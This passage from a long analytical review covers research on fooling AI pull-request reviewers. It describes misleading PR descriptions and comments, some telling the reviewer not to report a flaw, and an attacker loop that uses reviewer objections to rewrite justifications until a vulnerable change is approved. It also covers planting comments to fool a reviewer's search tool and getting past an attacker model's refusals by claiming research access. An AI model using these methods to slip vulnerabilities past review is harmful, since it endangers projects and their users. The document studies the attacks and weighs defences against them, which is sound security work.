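| Grok Code Fast | 39.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 35.6% | 64.4% |

The same attacks succeeded about one time in 40 against Claude Opus 4.7 and nearly two times in three against GPT-5.4-nano. A project that runs its reviewer on a small model to save money takes a much larger risk than the results for the best models suggest.

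These rates come from a set of PRs filtered for difficulty. To save costs, the researchers first ran every PR past Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano and kept only those that at least one of the two approved. The other six models would therefore probably have refused a larger share of the full set.

The filter kept only PRs that at least one of the two screening models had mistakenly approved. If the reported reviews are the same ones used for screening, the two models' approval rates must add up to at least 100%, and they add up to 111.5%. Their place in the table is therefore little evidence of whether they are weaker than Kimi K2.5 or Grok Code Fast.

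The filter also hides some of the difference between framings. A PR with an unconvincing description entered the set only if it had fooled one of the small models, so the set contains only the most successful examples of the weakest framings.

### Claims that a reviewer can check

The most effective framings justified the change with something outside the diff. Weaker agents refused fewer than 40% of the PRs when the description cited an earlier approval, compatibility with another package or a bug that users had supposedly run into. The least effective framing overall presented the vulnerable change as a security improvement, and even the weaker agents refused more than half of those PRs. The Copilot test and the misleading template both used this kind of description, which may be one reason the template did so badly. A different description might have fooled Copilot more often.

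GLM-5 provides the clearest evidence that the description changed the verdict. It did worst on PRs that cited an earlier approval. Of the changes it approved under that framing, it rejected over 80% when the same code appeared under other framings. Its refusal rate across the benchmark was 83%, so these changes were not unusually hard for it. In one case it rejected a diff for removing critical security features "under false pretenses", then approved the identical diff when the description cited a past decision.

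GPT-5.4-nano also checked some claims more carefully than others. It often detected that a PR contained no tests for the change when the description claimed that it did. It checked the list of changed files about three times as often when the description listed many small edits that were not in the diff as when the description of the same PRs offered a ready-made security analysis. It was much less careful with a claim about an earlier discussion, a claim that the diff could neither confirm nor refute.

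The agents could have checked some other claims but did not. A description might say, for example, that a deleted check was redundant because another part of the program did the same job. The agents could search the repository for that other part, but several instead identified the deleted check, repeated the author's explanation and approved the change. Kimi K2.5 was especially prone to this. These agents needed to test the explanation. Better detection of suspicious lines would not have helped them, because they had already seen the relevant code.

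Emotional appeals had less predictable effects. Grok Code Fast refused only 10% of the PRs that described suffering customers, its lowest rate under any framing, while DeepSeek V4-Flash refused 80% of them, far above its average. Individual framings have small samples and large standard errors, so results for one model under one framing are much less certain than the overall rates.

The two strongest agents reached similar refusal rates in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 described the PR as deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews, for instance as social engineering or an attempt to bring back a vulnerability. GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%, but it used its tools heavily and rejected many PRs because the description did not match the code. An agent can therefore resist most of these attacks without describing the PR as deceptive.

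However, more investigation did not guarantee better judgment. DeepSeek V4-Flash typically used its tools more than any other agent and still approved nearly half the PRs, while Claude Opus 4.7 used them about as often as the much weaker Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.5's mistakes tended to involve plausible engineering explanations. In one, it accepted that logging users in automatically after they confirmed an email address restored the intended behaviour, and approved the change.

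*SEVRA-BENCH* has no neutral description for comparison, so its overall rates combine cases where the reviewer misses a flaw with cases where it detects the flaw but accepts the excuse. GPT-5.4-nano might have approved many of these changes even without a description. The differences between framings are therefore better evidence of manipulation than the 64% figure.

### Comments that hardly changed detection

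*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, February 2026) found that misleading comments had almost no effect. Thornton wrote 100 programs (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), each with one known vulnerability. Most were 15 to 60 lines long. He made versions of each program that differed only in their comments, then asked eight models to list the vulnerabilities. The main experiment also varied the instructions and included 9,366 evaluations.

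The central comparison is between programs with no comments and programs with adversarial comments. The adversarial comments claimed, for example, that a security team had approved the code or that some outside system made it safe. Some also told the reviewer not to report the flaw, which makes them partly prompt injection. A flaw counted as detected if the model's answer contained at least one of the keywords Thornton had chosen for it.

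| Model | Detected, no comments | Detected, adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
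| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The last two columns count the programs on which a model's result changed. Thornton used McNemar's test, which excludes programs whose result stayed the same, to check whether the changes lean in one direction more than coin tosses would. DeepSeek Chat's result got worse on one program and better on five. Six tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time, and no other model came closer to a significant result.

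With around 100 programs per model, each of these tests could miss a modest effect, but the pooled results are more informative. Across 773 comparisons on all eight models, adding the comments made the models miss 48 flaws they had found before and find 53 they had missed. The miss rate fell by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 3.2 points to a rise of about 1.9, if the comparisons are treated as independent. An average effect as large as those in the CrossVul experiment would have shown up clearly. The three open-weight models at the bottom of the table also had plenty of room to get worse, so the result does not depend on the flaws being too obvious to miss.

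More elaborate comments did no better. Thornton tried fabricated review records, long distracting comments and false arguments that cited real standards, each on the first 30 programs. These made almost no difference compared with the same 30 programs without comments, where the models found 98% of the flaws. Detection had at first appeared to rise by 2 to 11 points because the 30 programs included none of the Java ones, which were the hardest.

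### Detection and approval

Like the template test and the results for the best models in *SEVRA-BENCH*, Thornton's result indicates that a strong model is hard to fool with one fixed claim. It can also be reconciled with the CrossVul experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 raised fewer alarms when told that the code was clean, but named the right flaw about as often as before. Thornton's keywords count only answers that mention the right kind of flaw, so his figures would not show a drop in false alarms. His sample also had no harmless programs, so he could not have measured a change in the false-alarm rate.

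The source of the claim may also matter. It came from the user in the CrossVul experiment and from the code under review in Thornton's, but none of these experiments tested the same claim from both sources, so this is a guess.

The results for weaker models are harder to explain. Thornton concludes that resistance to misleading comments does not depend on a model's ability, since his open-weight models missed far more flaws than the commercial ones but were no easier to mislead. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, the weaker agents approved far more malicious PRs than the strong ones, and their refusal rates varied a good deal with the description. Some of that gap must come from weaker agents simply missing flaws, as Thornton's weaker models also did, but that cannot explain why a model's verdict on the same code changes with the description.

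The difference in tasks probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Thornton asked for a list of vulnerabilities, and a model can list a flaw even if it accepts a claim that some outside system prevents its use. *SEVRA-BENCH* asked for a decision on whether to merge, and an agent that accepts the same claim will approve the change. Thornton's adversarial comments included such claims, which a reviewer cannot check and which worked well in *SEVRA-BENCH*. They may have failed in his test because the models did not have to decide whether to merge the code.

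His scoring could also have concealed a small effect. An adversarial comment often names the flaw in order to deny it, so a model that only repeats the comment can be credited with detecting the flaw. This error can only inflate detection in the commented version of a program, because the other version has no comment to repeat. Thornton argues that using the same keywords for both versions prevents bias, but that does not correct this error. When he checked 14 answers to the elaborate comments, he found one such case, or 7%, with an interval reaching 21%. An error rate in that range could hide a real drop in detection of several percentage points.

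An average effect near zero also doesn't rule out a successful attack, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable change to pass. With the comments added, Llama missed 12 flaws it had caught without them and caught 11 it had missed, so its result changed on nearly a quarter of the programs. Thornton ran each combination once, so many of these changes may be random variation between runs. At least one effect was probably not random, since the same adversarial comment led three of the five commercial models to miss an authorisation flaw in a Java program. An attacker who can test changes privately before submitting them can look for such cases.

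## How repeated attempts turn rejections into better framing

Claude Code and CodeRabbit rejected almost every PR that carried a fixed template, and they gave reasons. An attacker can use those reasons to write a better description.

### The refinement loop

The loop involves two language models, the reviewer *R* and a model *A* that writes for the attacker. If *d* is the vulnerable diff and *m*ₜ the metadata in round *t*, each round has two steps:

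review: *R*(*d*, *m*ₜ) → verdict *v*ₜ and objections *o*ₜ

rewrite: *A*(*d*, *m*ₜ, *o*ₜ) → new metadata *m*ₜ₊₁

The attacker begins with a diff that undoes an old security fix and has a model write a justification for it. The attacker then runs the project's review on a private copy of the project. If the reviewer objects, the attacker's model uses the objections to revise the justification. The loop stops when the reviewer approves or the attacker reaches a revision limit. Since the diff never changes, any change in the verdict must come from the justification's wording or from chance.

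*Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), the March version of the main study, allowed three revisions, so each change had at most four reviews. The ICSE version allowed ten revisions. In the March experiments, the attacker's model wrote code comments, a commit message and a description for the first draft, then revised only the description. Every review started afresh from the latest commit and the current description, so the reviewer had no record of the versions it had already rejected.

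The March loop was partly manual. An experienced security researcher checked, as far as was practical, that each diff undid the fix, and the team classified the reviews by hand. A review that raised no security concerns, or only minor ones, counted as an approval and ended the loop.

### What the attacker needs

Targets are easy to find. Mitropoulos and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that run Claude Code on pull requests and have a published vulnerability. They stopped at ten projects, which gave them 17 old flaws to reintroduce.

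The attacker also needs a way to run the project's reviewer. If the project built its reviewer with Claude Code, the instructions are usually in a public workflow file, and the attacker can run them on the same model. CodeRabbit's internal instructions are not public, so the attacker needs access to the hosted service and can use it to review a copy of the project.

Each round cost under $2 in the ICSE version, so a first draft and ten revisions would cost less than $22. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* repeated the text-rewriting attack in October 2026 on 159 vulnerabilities, with up to five reviews each, using Claude Sonnet 5 as both attacker and reviewer. The total was $334, or about $2.10 per vulnerability. Only 13 attempts met that paper's stricter standard, which requires a working exploit, so each success cost about $26. Against a reviewer built on GPT-5.5,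 the researchers spent $232 for two successes, or $116 each, a price that would deter very few attackers.

The attacker's model may be a bigger obstacle, because it can refuse. In preliminary tests for the October paper, GPT-5.5 usually declined to act as the attacker, which was one reason the researchers chose Sonnet 5. They had also applied to the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes that give security researchers wider access, and they told the model they were doing research on repositories they owned. Refused attempts did not use up a round, so the reported success rates do not reflect them. Someone without such access might meet more refusals, but could switch to an open-weight model, whose developer cannot control how people run it.

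### What a rejection reveals

When a reviewer explains a rejection, the attacker learns which concern the next version has to address. Honest contributors rely on the same information. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* cites an experiment called SWE-Review, in which coding agents revised 100 patches that a reviewer had correctly rejected. The agents resolved 8% of the issues when they saw only the verdict and 21% when they also saw an explanation. The October paper found that fuller feedback also helped attackers who rewrite the code itself.

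A reviewer may reject a PR for a reason that has little to do with the flaw the attacker is restoring. That blocks the PR once, but it may give the attacker an easier objection to answer. In the research tool local-deep-research, the change deleted a protection that had stopped outsiders from making the server fetch addresses of their choice. In the published extract from the first review, the reviewer warns of a different problem, a forged header in web requests. The reviewer approved the change after revisions to the description. When the researchers removed the description, the reviewer found the original flaw and rated it as high severity. If the header was the main objection, the attacker only had to answer that, and the real flaw never came up.

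Unlike the templates, which made general claims, the refined descriptions discussed the specific lines under review. For instance, they argued that the deleted check had never worked or that other protections made it unnecessary. These arguments give the reviewer claims to evaluate, which it may misjudge.

The false proof in the strapi case is an example. The PR's first draft received a mixed review. A revised description added the proof, and the reviewer then approved the change and rated its security ten out of ten. It could have checked the proof's assumptions against the code. With the description removed, the same reviewer called the missing validation a critical concern, so it could detect the problem.

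Research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the people they talk to, partly supports the idea that detailed reasoning is what persuades them. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different one taken from another model. In the cases closest to a framing attack, the first answer was right and the challenge was wrong. The models gave up these correct answers 16% of the time when the challenge contained only the other model's answer, 34% when it included about half of that model's reasoning, and 45% when it included all of it.

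However, a blunt one-line statement that the answer should be something else made the models give up a correct answer 76% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the longer challenges included an instruction to weigh the new reasoning against the model's own analysis. These were also older models answering quiz questions from a user, and a model has more reason to please a user than the author of a PR. Still, the result suggests that technical detail is not always more persuasive than confident assertion.

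The results in *SEVRA-BENCH* are consistent with this. Of its 15 framings, claims of earlier approval, invented bug reports and fabricated expert assessments most often got past at least one of the benchmark's two small screening models. Two of these three rely on someone else's authority. Technical arguments may therefore be what works against stronger reviewers, which check or distrust claims of authority, but they may be unnecessary against weak ones.

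Rewriting a PR's description cannot resolve every objection. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* describes a PR to send, a package that serves files over the web, in which the reviewer asked for a missing check on which directories users could reach. A new description could not supply the check, and the reviewer kept asking for changes. Evidence in the project's history is also hard to counter with a new description. In the March experiments, one PR, to the build tool shakapacker, was still without approval after three revisions. Mitropoulos and colleagues think the likely reason is that the message on the original fix began by announcing a critical security fix in capital letters. That evidence may only have delayed the attack, since every Claude Code case ended in approval in the ICSE version, which allowed more revisions.

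### Learning and luck

A loop that stops at the first approval would sometimes succeed even if the attacker learned nothing, because reviewers do not always give the same verdict on the same PR and each revision is another try. Two experiments in the appendix to the ICSE version help to separate the effect of learning from the effect of chance.

One is the set of ten repeat reviews of each rejected baseline PR, which the table below breaks down by reviewer. In the other, the researchers returned to the cases where the first misleading draft had failed but refinement had later succeeded. For each case, the attacker's model wrote ten new drafts from the original instructions without seeing any objections. The refinement loop also allowed up to ten revisions.

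| Experiment | Claude Code | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral PR reviewed again: approvals | 7 of 160 (4%) | 11 of 130 (8%) |
| Neutral PR reviewed again: cases approved at least once | 2 of 16 | 2 of 13 |
| Fresh drafts without feedback: approvals | 13 of 90 (14%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Fresh drafts without feedback: cases approved at least once | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

The researchers conclude that repeatedly submitting the same neutral PR is not a viable attack. That holds for 25 of the 29 cases, where ten reviews produced no approvals. In the other four, 35% of Claude Code's reviews and 55% of CodeRabbit's were approvals, so an attacker who found such a case could keep resubmitting the PR.

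The fresh drafts show a similar pattern. If every draft had the same chance *p* of approval, the chance that at least one of *k* drafts gets through would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 14% and ten drafts, this comes to 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. Fresh drafts should then have succeeded in about seven of the nine Claude Code cases, but they succeeded in four. The likely explanation is that *p* differs from case to case. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies how to spend a fixed budget of attempts at solving problems with language models, gives each problem its own chance *p*ᵢ and averages over the problems:

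1 − average of (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ

For more than one attempt, this is lower than the first formula gives for the same average chance, unless all the *p*ᵢ are equal. If each draft had a 32.5% chance of approval in four of the nine cases and no chance in the other five, the average would still be 14%, but ten drafts would produce an approval in about 44% of cases, as observed. The real chances surely didn't split this neatly, but the results are hard to explain without some clustering. If the 13 approvals had fallen at random among the 90 drafts, they would have landed in four or fewer cases only about once in a thousand times.

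CodeRabbit's fresh drafts show no such clustering. If every draft had the same chance of approval, just under 4%, two or three of the eight cases would be expected to succeed, and three did. Three approvals are too few to show much either way, though the results of CodeRabbit's repeated reviews of neutral PRs were strongly clustered.

Clustering limits what an attacker can gain from persistence alone. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined this effect in models that attempt the same problems many times. For any one problem, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially as attempts increase. Across a set with enough very hard problems, the average chance of this falls far more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. Nine cases are too few to fit such a curve, but an attacker can expect a similar pattern, with new drafts bringing quick success on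 the easy cases and little progress after that.

Refinement succeeded in all nine Claude Code cases, including the five in which 50 fresh drafts had failed. According to *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, none of the main study's Claude Code successes needed more than four revisions, so refinement also used fewer reviews than the ten fresh drafts.

Selecting only cases where refinement had already succeeded could exaggerate its benefit, but the effect should be small here. Every Claude Code attack eventually succeeded, so the nine cases were all those with a rejected first draft. For CodeRabbit, the selection left out only one such case. A more serious limitation is that the main results come from one run of the loop per case, and a few attacks might fail in a second run.

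Approvals of refined PRs were also more stable than approvals of fresh drafts. Mitropoulos and colleagues had each successful fresh draft reviewed five more times, and none passed more than three of those reviews. Refined PRs passed again in 76% of repeated reviews by Claude Code and 66% of those by CodeRabbit. Luck still contributed to some of the final approvals, because the loop stops at the first success.

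The experiment with fresh drafts removed both the reviewer's objections and the chance to improve an earlier draft. A model might write a more convincing description on its third try even if it knew only that the first two had failed. To measure the effect of the objections alone, the researchers would have needed a loop that returned the verdict without the reasons. The October paper includes that comparison for attacks that rewrite code, but not for attacks that rewrite text.

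### Does the defender have only one chance?

Mitropoulos and colleagues argue that the attacker has an important advantage because they can try any number of messages against a known review system, while the project has a single chance to catch the vulnerability. This fairly describes a project that publishes its review instructions, starts every review afresh and relies on the result. The attacker makes the failed attempts in private, so the maintainers see only one polished PR from a contributor with no history of rejections.

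The March experiments show how such a rehearsal would work. The researchers ran every review in an isolated local copy and never submitted a PR to a real project, so the experiments do not show how often a PR that passes in rehearsal also passes in public. The copy was also inexact, because the researchers let the reviewer search files, read the version history and look things up on the web, but refused its requests to install packages or run code. A live reviewer with permission to run code might catch more.

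The repeated reviews suggest that, if the live reviewer behaved exactly like the copy, the first public submission of a refined PR would succeed about three times in four against Claude Code and two times in three against CodeRabbit. Differences between the live reviewer and the copy would probably lower those rates, because the attacker tuned the text to the copy.

Private settings can create such a difference. A project can keep its CodeRabbit configuration in a public file. CodeRabbit's *configuration overview* ranks that file below overrides set in the web interface for an organisation or, for some enterprise customers, a whole workspace, and CodeRabbit doesn't merge these sources by default. An outsider who copies the public file may be testing framings against settings the project doesn't use. The protection depends on what the hidden settings change, and nobody has tested it against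 a refinement loop.

An attacker who can't reproduce the reviewer has to practise on public PRs. Each rejection stays on the PR page with the objections to the old description, and a maintainer who sees the description change while the code stays the same has good reason to be suspicious. The attacker can open a new PR instead, and an automated reviewer may not connect the two. CodeRabbit can store lessons from its reviews, which it calls learnings. It applies those it infers by itself only to the PR they came from until that PR merges, so what it infers from a rejected attack won't help it recognise the next attempt in a new PR. The restriction also stops an outsider from using an unmerged PR to influence other reviews with false lessons about the project.

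A reviewer that can read the earlier rounds should be harder to mislead through repeated attempts. In a March case involving the media player xbmc, the reviewer rejected the first draft and called its security analysis misleading. It then approved a later version, objecting only to an empty block of code. Access to the first review would have shown it that this author had already misdescribed the same change.

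*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* tested a reviewer that could read the PR's public review history and was instructed to verify that the author had resolved earlier concerns. The attacker revised a single PR, and each review ran in a new session. Text rewriting succeeded much less often than in the main study, but the reviewer also used a newer model and could run code, the attacker had fewer rounds, and success required a working exploit. The paper did not test the same reviewer without the history, so we can't tell how much the history contributed.

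Memory could also help the attacker. Kim and Khashabi presented the same disagreement to models in two ways. In one, a user challenged the model's answer in the next turn of a conversation. In the other, the model judged both answers side by side. Seven of the eight models changed their answer more often in the conversation. When the first answer was right, the models abandoned it 45% of the time on average in the conversation and about 31% when judging. This suggests that a reviewer may give way more easily if the author's rebuttal arrives as a reply in a continuing conversation than if the reviewer reads the history as evidence in a new session, as in the October experiment.

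Random variation between reviews also weakens the claim that there is only one chance, for both sides. This variation can be large when the verdict is detailed. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of pull requests written by coding agents, had one open-weight model score 19 PRs three times each under identical conditions. The overall score was the same all three times for only five PRs and differed by at least one point for ten. The ICSE reviewers made a much coarser choice, between approving and rejecting, and were more consistent. In 25 of 29 cases, they rejected the neutral PR every time.

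Because an AI reviewer's verdict on the same PR can vary between runs, a well-rehearsed PR can still fail when the attacker submits it publicly, but it may pass on a second submission. A project can use this variation defensively by running several independent reviews and requiring all of them to approve. If every refined PR had a 76% chance of passing Claude Code's review, 44% would pass three in a row. For CodeRabbit, at 66%, 29% would. These are minimum estimates because some PRs pass almost every time and others rarely, and the first kind would keep passing repeated reviews. An attacker who knew about the rule could also rehearse against it, but each round would take three times as many reviews.

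Attackers can't rehearse as easily against a human reviewer. Mitropoulos and colleagues did not test their PRs on people, but they judged that the descriptions would certainly have made human reviewers suspicious. If they are right, the loop carries a risk for the attacker that the experiments did not measure. Each revision makes the description more convincing to the AI reviewer, but nothing in the loop keeps it believable to a maintainer, who may wonder why a small deletion needs a formal proof.

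## Success rates of repeated attempts against Claude Code and CodeRabbit

With repeated attempts, Alexopoulos and colleagues got approval for all 17 vulnerable changes they submitted to Claude Code (100%) and 15 of the 16 they submitted to CodeRabbit (94%), or 32 of 33 overall (97%). The March version of the study reported 88% for Claude Code, also on 17 changes, but counted successes differently. Neither version's figure measures the chance that a single submission to a live project would be approved.

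### Projects, flaws and verdicts

The researchers looked for projects that routinely used one of the two reviewers. Each project needed a published vulnerability and more than ten successful AI reviews on merged pull requests. The researchers stopped searching once they had ten projects for each reviewer. If a project had several published vulnerabilities, they picked two at random.

The resulting 33 flaws cover nine programming languages and 24 types of weakness. The projects range in popularity from 314 GitHub stars to about 71,000 for Strapi. They also include Ghost, a publishing platform, and Kibana, a tool for searching and charting data. The projects are real and varied, but they are not a random sample, so the results don't show in what share of all projects an attack would succeed.

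The researchers reconstructed each project's Claude Code set-up by running the tool in a container on a local copy of the project, with the project's own review instructions. CodeRabbit is a commercial app that projects install on GitHub, so they tested the product itself by having it review private copies of the projects there.

Two authors with security experience independently read every review and labelled it as an approval, a rejection or unclear. If they disagreed, the harsher label stood, so a review counted as an approval only if both labelled it one. Both knew that every PR was an attack, because the test included no sound changes. This could have biased their labels, but the reviews were usually easy to label because they tend to put serious problems under headings that identify them as major security issues. The researchers have released the raw reviews for others to check.

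### Approvals at each stage

The table below gives the running total of approvals. The first draft is the description the attacker's model generated before receiving any objections.

| Stage | Claude Code | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline PR with neutral text | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
| First misleading draft | 8 of 17 | 7 of 16 |
| After up to two revisions | 13 of 17 | 10 of 16 |
| After up to ten revisions | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |

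Even leaving out all four changes that passed at baseline, the first drafts, written without any feedback, won approval for at least 11 of the 29 changes that the reviewers had rejected with neutral text. The fixed templates had won approval for only one of those 29, with seven versions of each PR. Arguments written for a particular change were therefore far more effective than generic claims.

*SEVRA-BENCH* also used descriptions written for each flaw, and Claude Opus 4.7 approved only 2.4% of its malicious PRs. Opus 4.7 is newer than the models behind the ICSE reviews, which probably explains part of the gap. The attacks also differed, because Alexopoulos and colleagues designed their first drafts to avoid the appeals to authority that revealed the templates as attacks, while several framings in *SEVRA-BENCH* rely on such appeals.

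Each reviewer rejected nine first drafts. Claude Code approved five of its nine within two revisions and the other four by the fourth. CodeRabbit approved three within two revisions and five more by the tenth, but never approved the last. With only nine cases each, the difference after two revisions could easily be chance. The later rounds are better evidence that CodeRabbit needed more revisions, since it still had cases left after the fourth revision and Claude Code had none.

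The reported success rate depends heavily on how many revisions the researchers allowed. It would have been 45% (15 of 33) with no revisions and 70% (23 of 33) with two. Allowing more attempts can't lower the rate, so a success rate for this kind of attack means little without the number of attempts allowed.

Some of the approved changes restored very serious flaws. One, in the database tool whodb, lets an attacker reach files outside the folder the program is supposed to use, and has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. Another, in the AI desktop application cherry-studio, lets an attacker run commands on the user's computer, and Claude Code approved the first draft of the change that restored it. Both descriptions presented the existing protection as worthless or harmful, without claiming that the change added protection, and the reviewer agreed. Openly removing a check while disputing its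 value avoids the contradiction between description and code that exposed many of the templates.

### The change that CodeRabbit kept rejecting

The one failure was a change to pgadmin4, a tool for administering databases. It restored a call to `eval`, a function that runs text as program code, in a place where an attacker could supply the text. CodeRabbit objected to the call in every round, whatever the description claimed, and the researchers gave up after the tenth revision.

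They attribute this to CodeRabbit's simpler reasoning. A reviewer that objects to every dangerous call of this kind would also reject some legitimate uses, but an attacker cannot persuade it to drop the objection. Claude Code seems to have been easier to persuade. It approved both cherry-studio changes on the first draft, including one that restored a code-injection flaw, the same broad type as the flaw in pgadmin4.

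Simple checks also have a weakness, which the researchers exploited. CodeRabbit's posted reviews show the searches it ran to reach its verdict, and the attacker's model could use that information. One change to the monitoring platform centreon removed code that made user input safe to display. CodeRabbit ran a text search to confirm that the protection was present, but the search matched a comment that the attacker had added. CodeRabbit then withdrew its objection, although the program was still vulnerable.

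The attacker got this approval by supplying false evidence to a search tool, which had little to do with framing. The deception would have failed if the search had ignored comments. Alexopoulos and colleagues do not report how many of CodeRabbit's approvals depended on the same weakness, so the CodeRabbit total combines two kinds of deception in unknown proportions.

### Why one version reports 88% and the other 97%

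In the March version, 15 of the 17 attacks on Claude Code succeeded. One of the other two, the shakapacker change, still had no approval after three revisions, the most that version allowed. The reviewer let the other change through even without the misleading text, so that attack did not count as a success because the framing had not made the difference.

The ICSE version allowed ten revisions, and Claude Code approved the shakapacker change after the fourth. The ICSE version also counted every change that ended in approval, including the one to the MCP software kit that Claude Code had approved with neutral text. Those two cases raise the success rate from 15 of 17 (88%) to 17 of 17 (100%), so the increase doesn't mean that Claude Code became easier to fool between March and October. Adding CodeRabbit's 15 of 16 gives the headline figure of 97%.

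The ICSE version has the higher percentage despite a stricter rule on mixed reviews, which the March headline measure counted as successes.

Leaving out the changes that passed with neutral text gives a better measure of the metadata's effect. Claude Code rejected 16 PRs at baseline and later approved all 16. CodeRabbit rejected 13 and later approved 12. When the researchers removed all the metadata from the successful PRs, only those that had passed at baseline still passed, which supports this count.

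An even stricter count also excludes the four changes that received an approval when the researchers just resubmitted the neutral PR, since an attacker might have got those through without arguing for them.

| What is counted | Claude Code | CodeRabbit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes that ended in approval | 17 of 17 (100%) | 15 of 16 (94%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |
| Only changes rejected at baseline | 16 of 16 (100%) | 12 of 13 (92%) | 28 of 29 (97%) |
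| Only changes rejected at baseline and in all ten resubmissions | 14 of 14 (100%) | at least 10 of 11 (91%) | at least 24 of 25 (96%) |

The last row is given as "at least" because it is unclear whether the pgadmin4 failure is among the 25. The overall rate hardly changes between rows. The headline figure includes four cases that provide no evidence about framing, but removing them doesn't weaken the result.

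### From a rehearsed approval to a live submission

Alexopoulos and colleagues reran the review of each approved PR five more times. Claude Code approved the PR again in 76% of the repeat reviews (about 65 of 85), and CodeRabbit did so in 66% (about 50 of 75).

These figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if an attacker rehearsed in private and then submitted the PR once to the real project:

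chance of approval = share of changes that passed in rehearsal × share of repeat reviews that approved again

The combined rate is 100% × 76%, or 76%, for Claude Code and 94% × 66%, or about 62%, for CodeRabbit. CodeRabbit's combined rate is below its 66% rerun rate because it includes the one change that never passed.

The estimate assumes that the live reviewer uses the same model, instructions and settings as the rehearsal copy. It also assumes that the attacker submits the first version that passes, without testing it again, and chooses flaws similar to those in the study. An attacker could raise the chance of approval by running the successful version through the rehearsal copy several times and revising it further if it failed too often. The researchers did not try that, so nobody knows how consistently such a PR could pass.

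Changes that passed at baseline could also distort the estimate. If CodeRabbit approved its three again in all 15 of their repeat reviews, the other 12 approved PRs would account for about 35 approvals in 60 repeat reviews, or 58%. Counting the pgadmin4 failure too, CodeRabbit would have about a 54% chance of approving one of the 13 ordinarily rejected changes in a single submission. The same adjustment for Claude Code's one baseline approval only lowers its estimate from 76% to 75%.

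The ten-point gap between the two reviewers' rerun rates is weak evidence that CodeRabbit is more reliable. Five reviews of one PR tend to have the same outcome, so 85 repeat reviews of 17 PRs are much less informative than reviews of 85 different PRs would be.

### How far the result extends

All these rates are imprecise because the samples are small. For 16 successes in 16 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 100%. For 12 in 13, it runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because most projects contributed two flaws and the results of reviews under the same project's instructions are likely to be correlated. Even the lower ends of these ranges would be a serious problem for a project that merges whatever its AI reviewer approves.

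The results also come from late-2025 models. The Claude Code reviews used Anthropic's 4.5 generation. Later studies have tested Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, but this experiment cannot show whether the loop would work as well against those models.

In the Claude Code tests, the same model wrote the descriptions and reviewed them. This could have helped the attacker if a model is especially likely to accept arguments written in its own style, or is good at predicting what a copy of itself will accept. CodeRabbit, which combines several models, resisted longer, which is consistent with that explanation. But CodeRabbit also differs from Claude Code in its instructions, tools and feedback, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Alexopoulos and colleagues leave other pairings of attacker and reviewer to future work. The tested arrangement is realistic for projects that publish their configuration,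 because an attacker can see which model reviews the code and use the same one.

The baseline may exaggerate the effect of deception. Its text only named the changed files, which is less explanation than an honest contributor would normally give for deleting a security check. A reviewer might reject such a PR partly because it lacks an explanation, so some of the difference between the baseline and the misleading drafts could come from having any explanation at all, true or false. Testing honest PRs that remove obsolete checks, with and without a proper description, would have helped separate the effect of deception from the effect of having an explanation. It would also have shown how many good changes these reviewers reject, which matters because a reviewer that rejected every PR would block every attack.

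CodeRabbit's three baseline approvals also make the attack's success rate harder to interpret. They came from a bug whose details the researchers are withholding until CodeRabbit has had time to address it, and the researchers do not report running the refinement loop with their simulated fix in place. Without the bug, the attack could have succeeded on anywhere from 12 (75%) to 15 (94%) of the 16 changes. An attacker who discovered the bug would not have needed a persuasive description for those three.

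An approval in this study is also not the same as a successful attack on users. Two authors checked that each change reversed the logic of the original fix, but they did not run an exploit to prove that the flaw had returned. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, which required a working exploit, found much lower success rates for rewritten text. No maintainer read the PRs, either. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that human review, automated tests and static analysis may still block a merge after an AI reviewer approves it. They claim that an attacker can defeat one security check, which matters more as projects come to depend on it.

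### Responses from maintainers and CodeRabbit

The researchers reported their findings to the maintainers of the projects they studied. Three replied positively, and Strapi's security team was among those who sent constructive comments. The researchers also met online with a whodb developer to discuss how to reduce the risk. None of the replies they describe includes a decision to change how a project uses AI review.

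CodeRabbit acknowledged both the framing attacks and the bug behind its baseline approvals after receiving a report on them. In the revision of 28 October 2026, Alexopoulos and colleagues still described the report as under internal discussion and did not mention a released fix. Spinellis had announced the paper's acceptance five days earlier, without mentioning any further response from CodeRabbit or the projects.

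The paper's account of the disclosure does not mention Anthropic, whose models ran the Claude Code reviews. The maintainers can change their review instructions and decide how much an approval counts, but only Anthropic can train its models to resist this kind of argument.

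## Tests that require a working exploit

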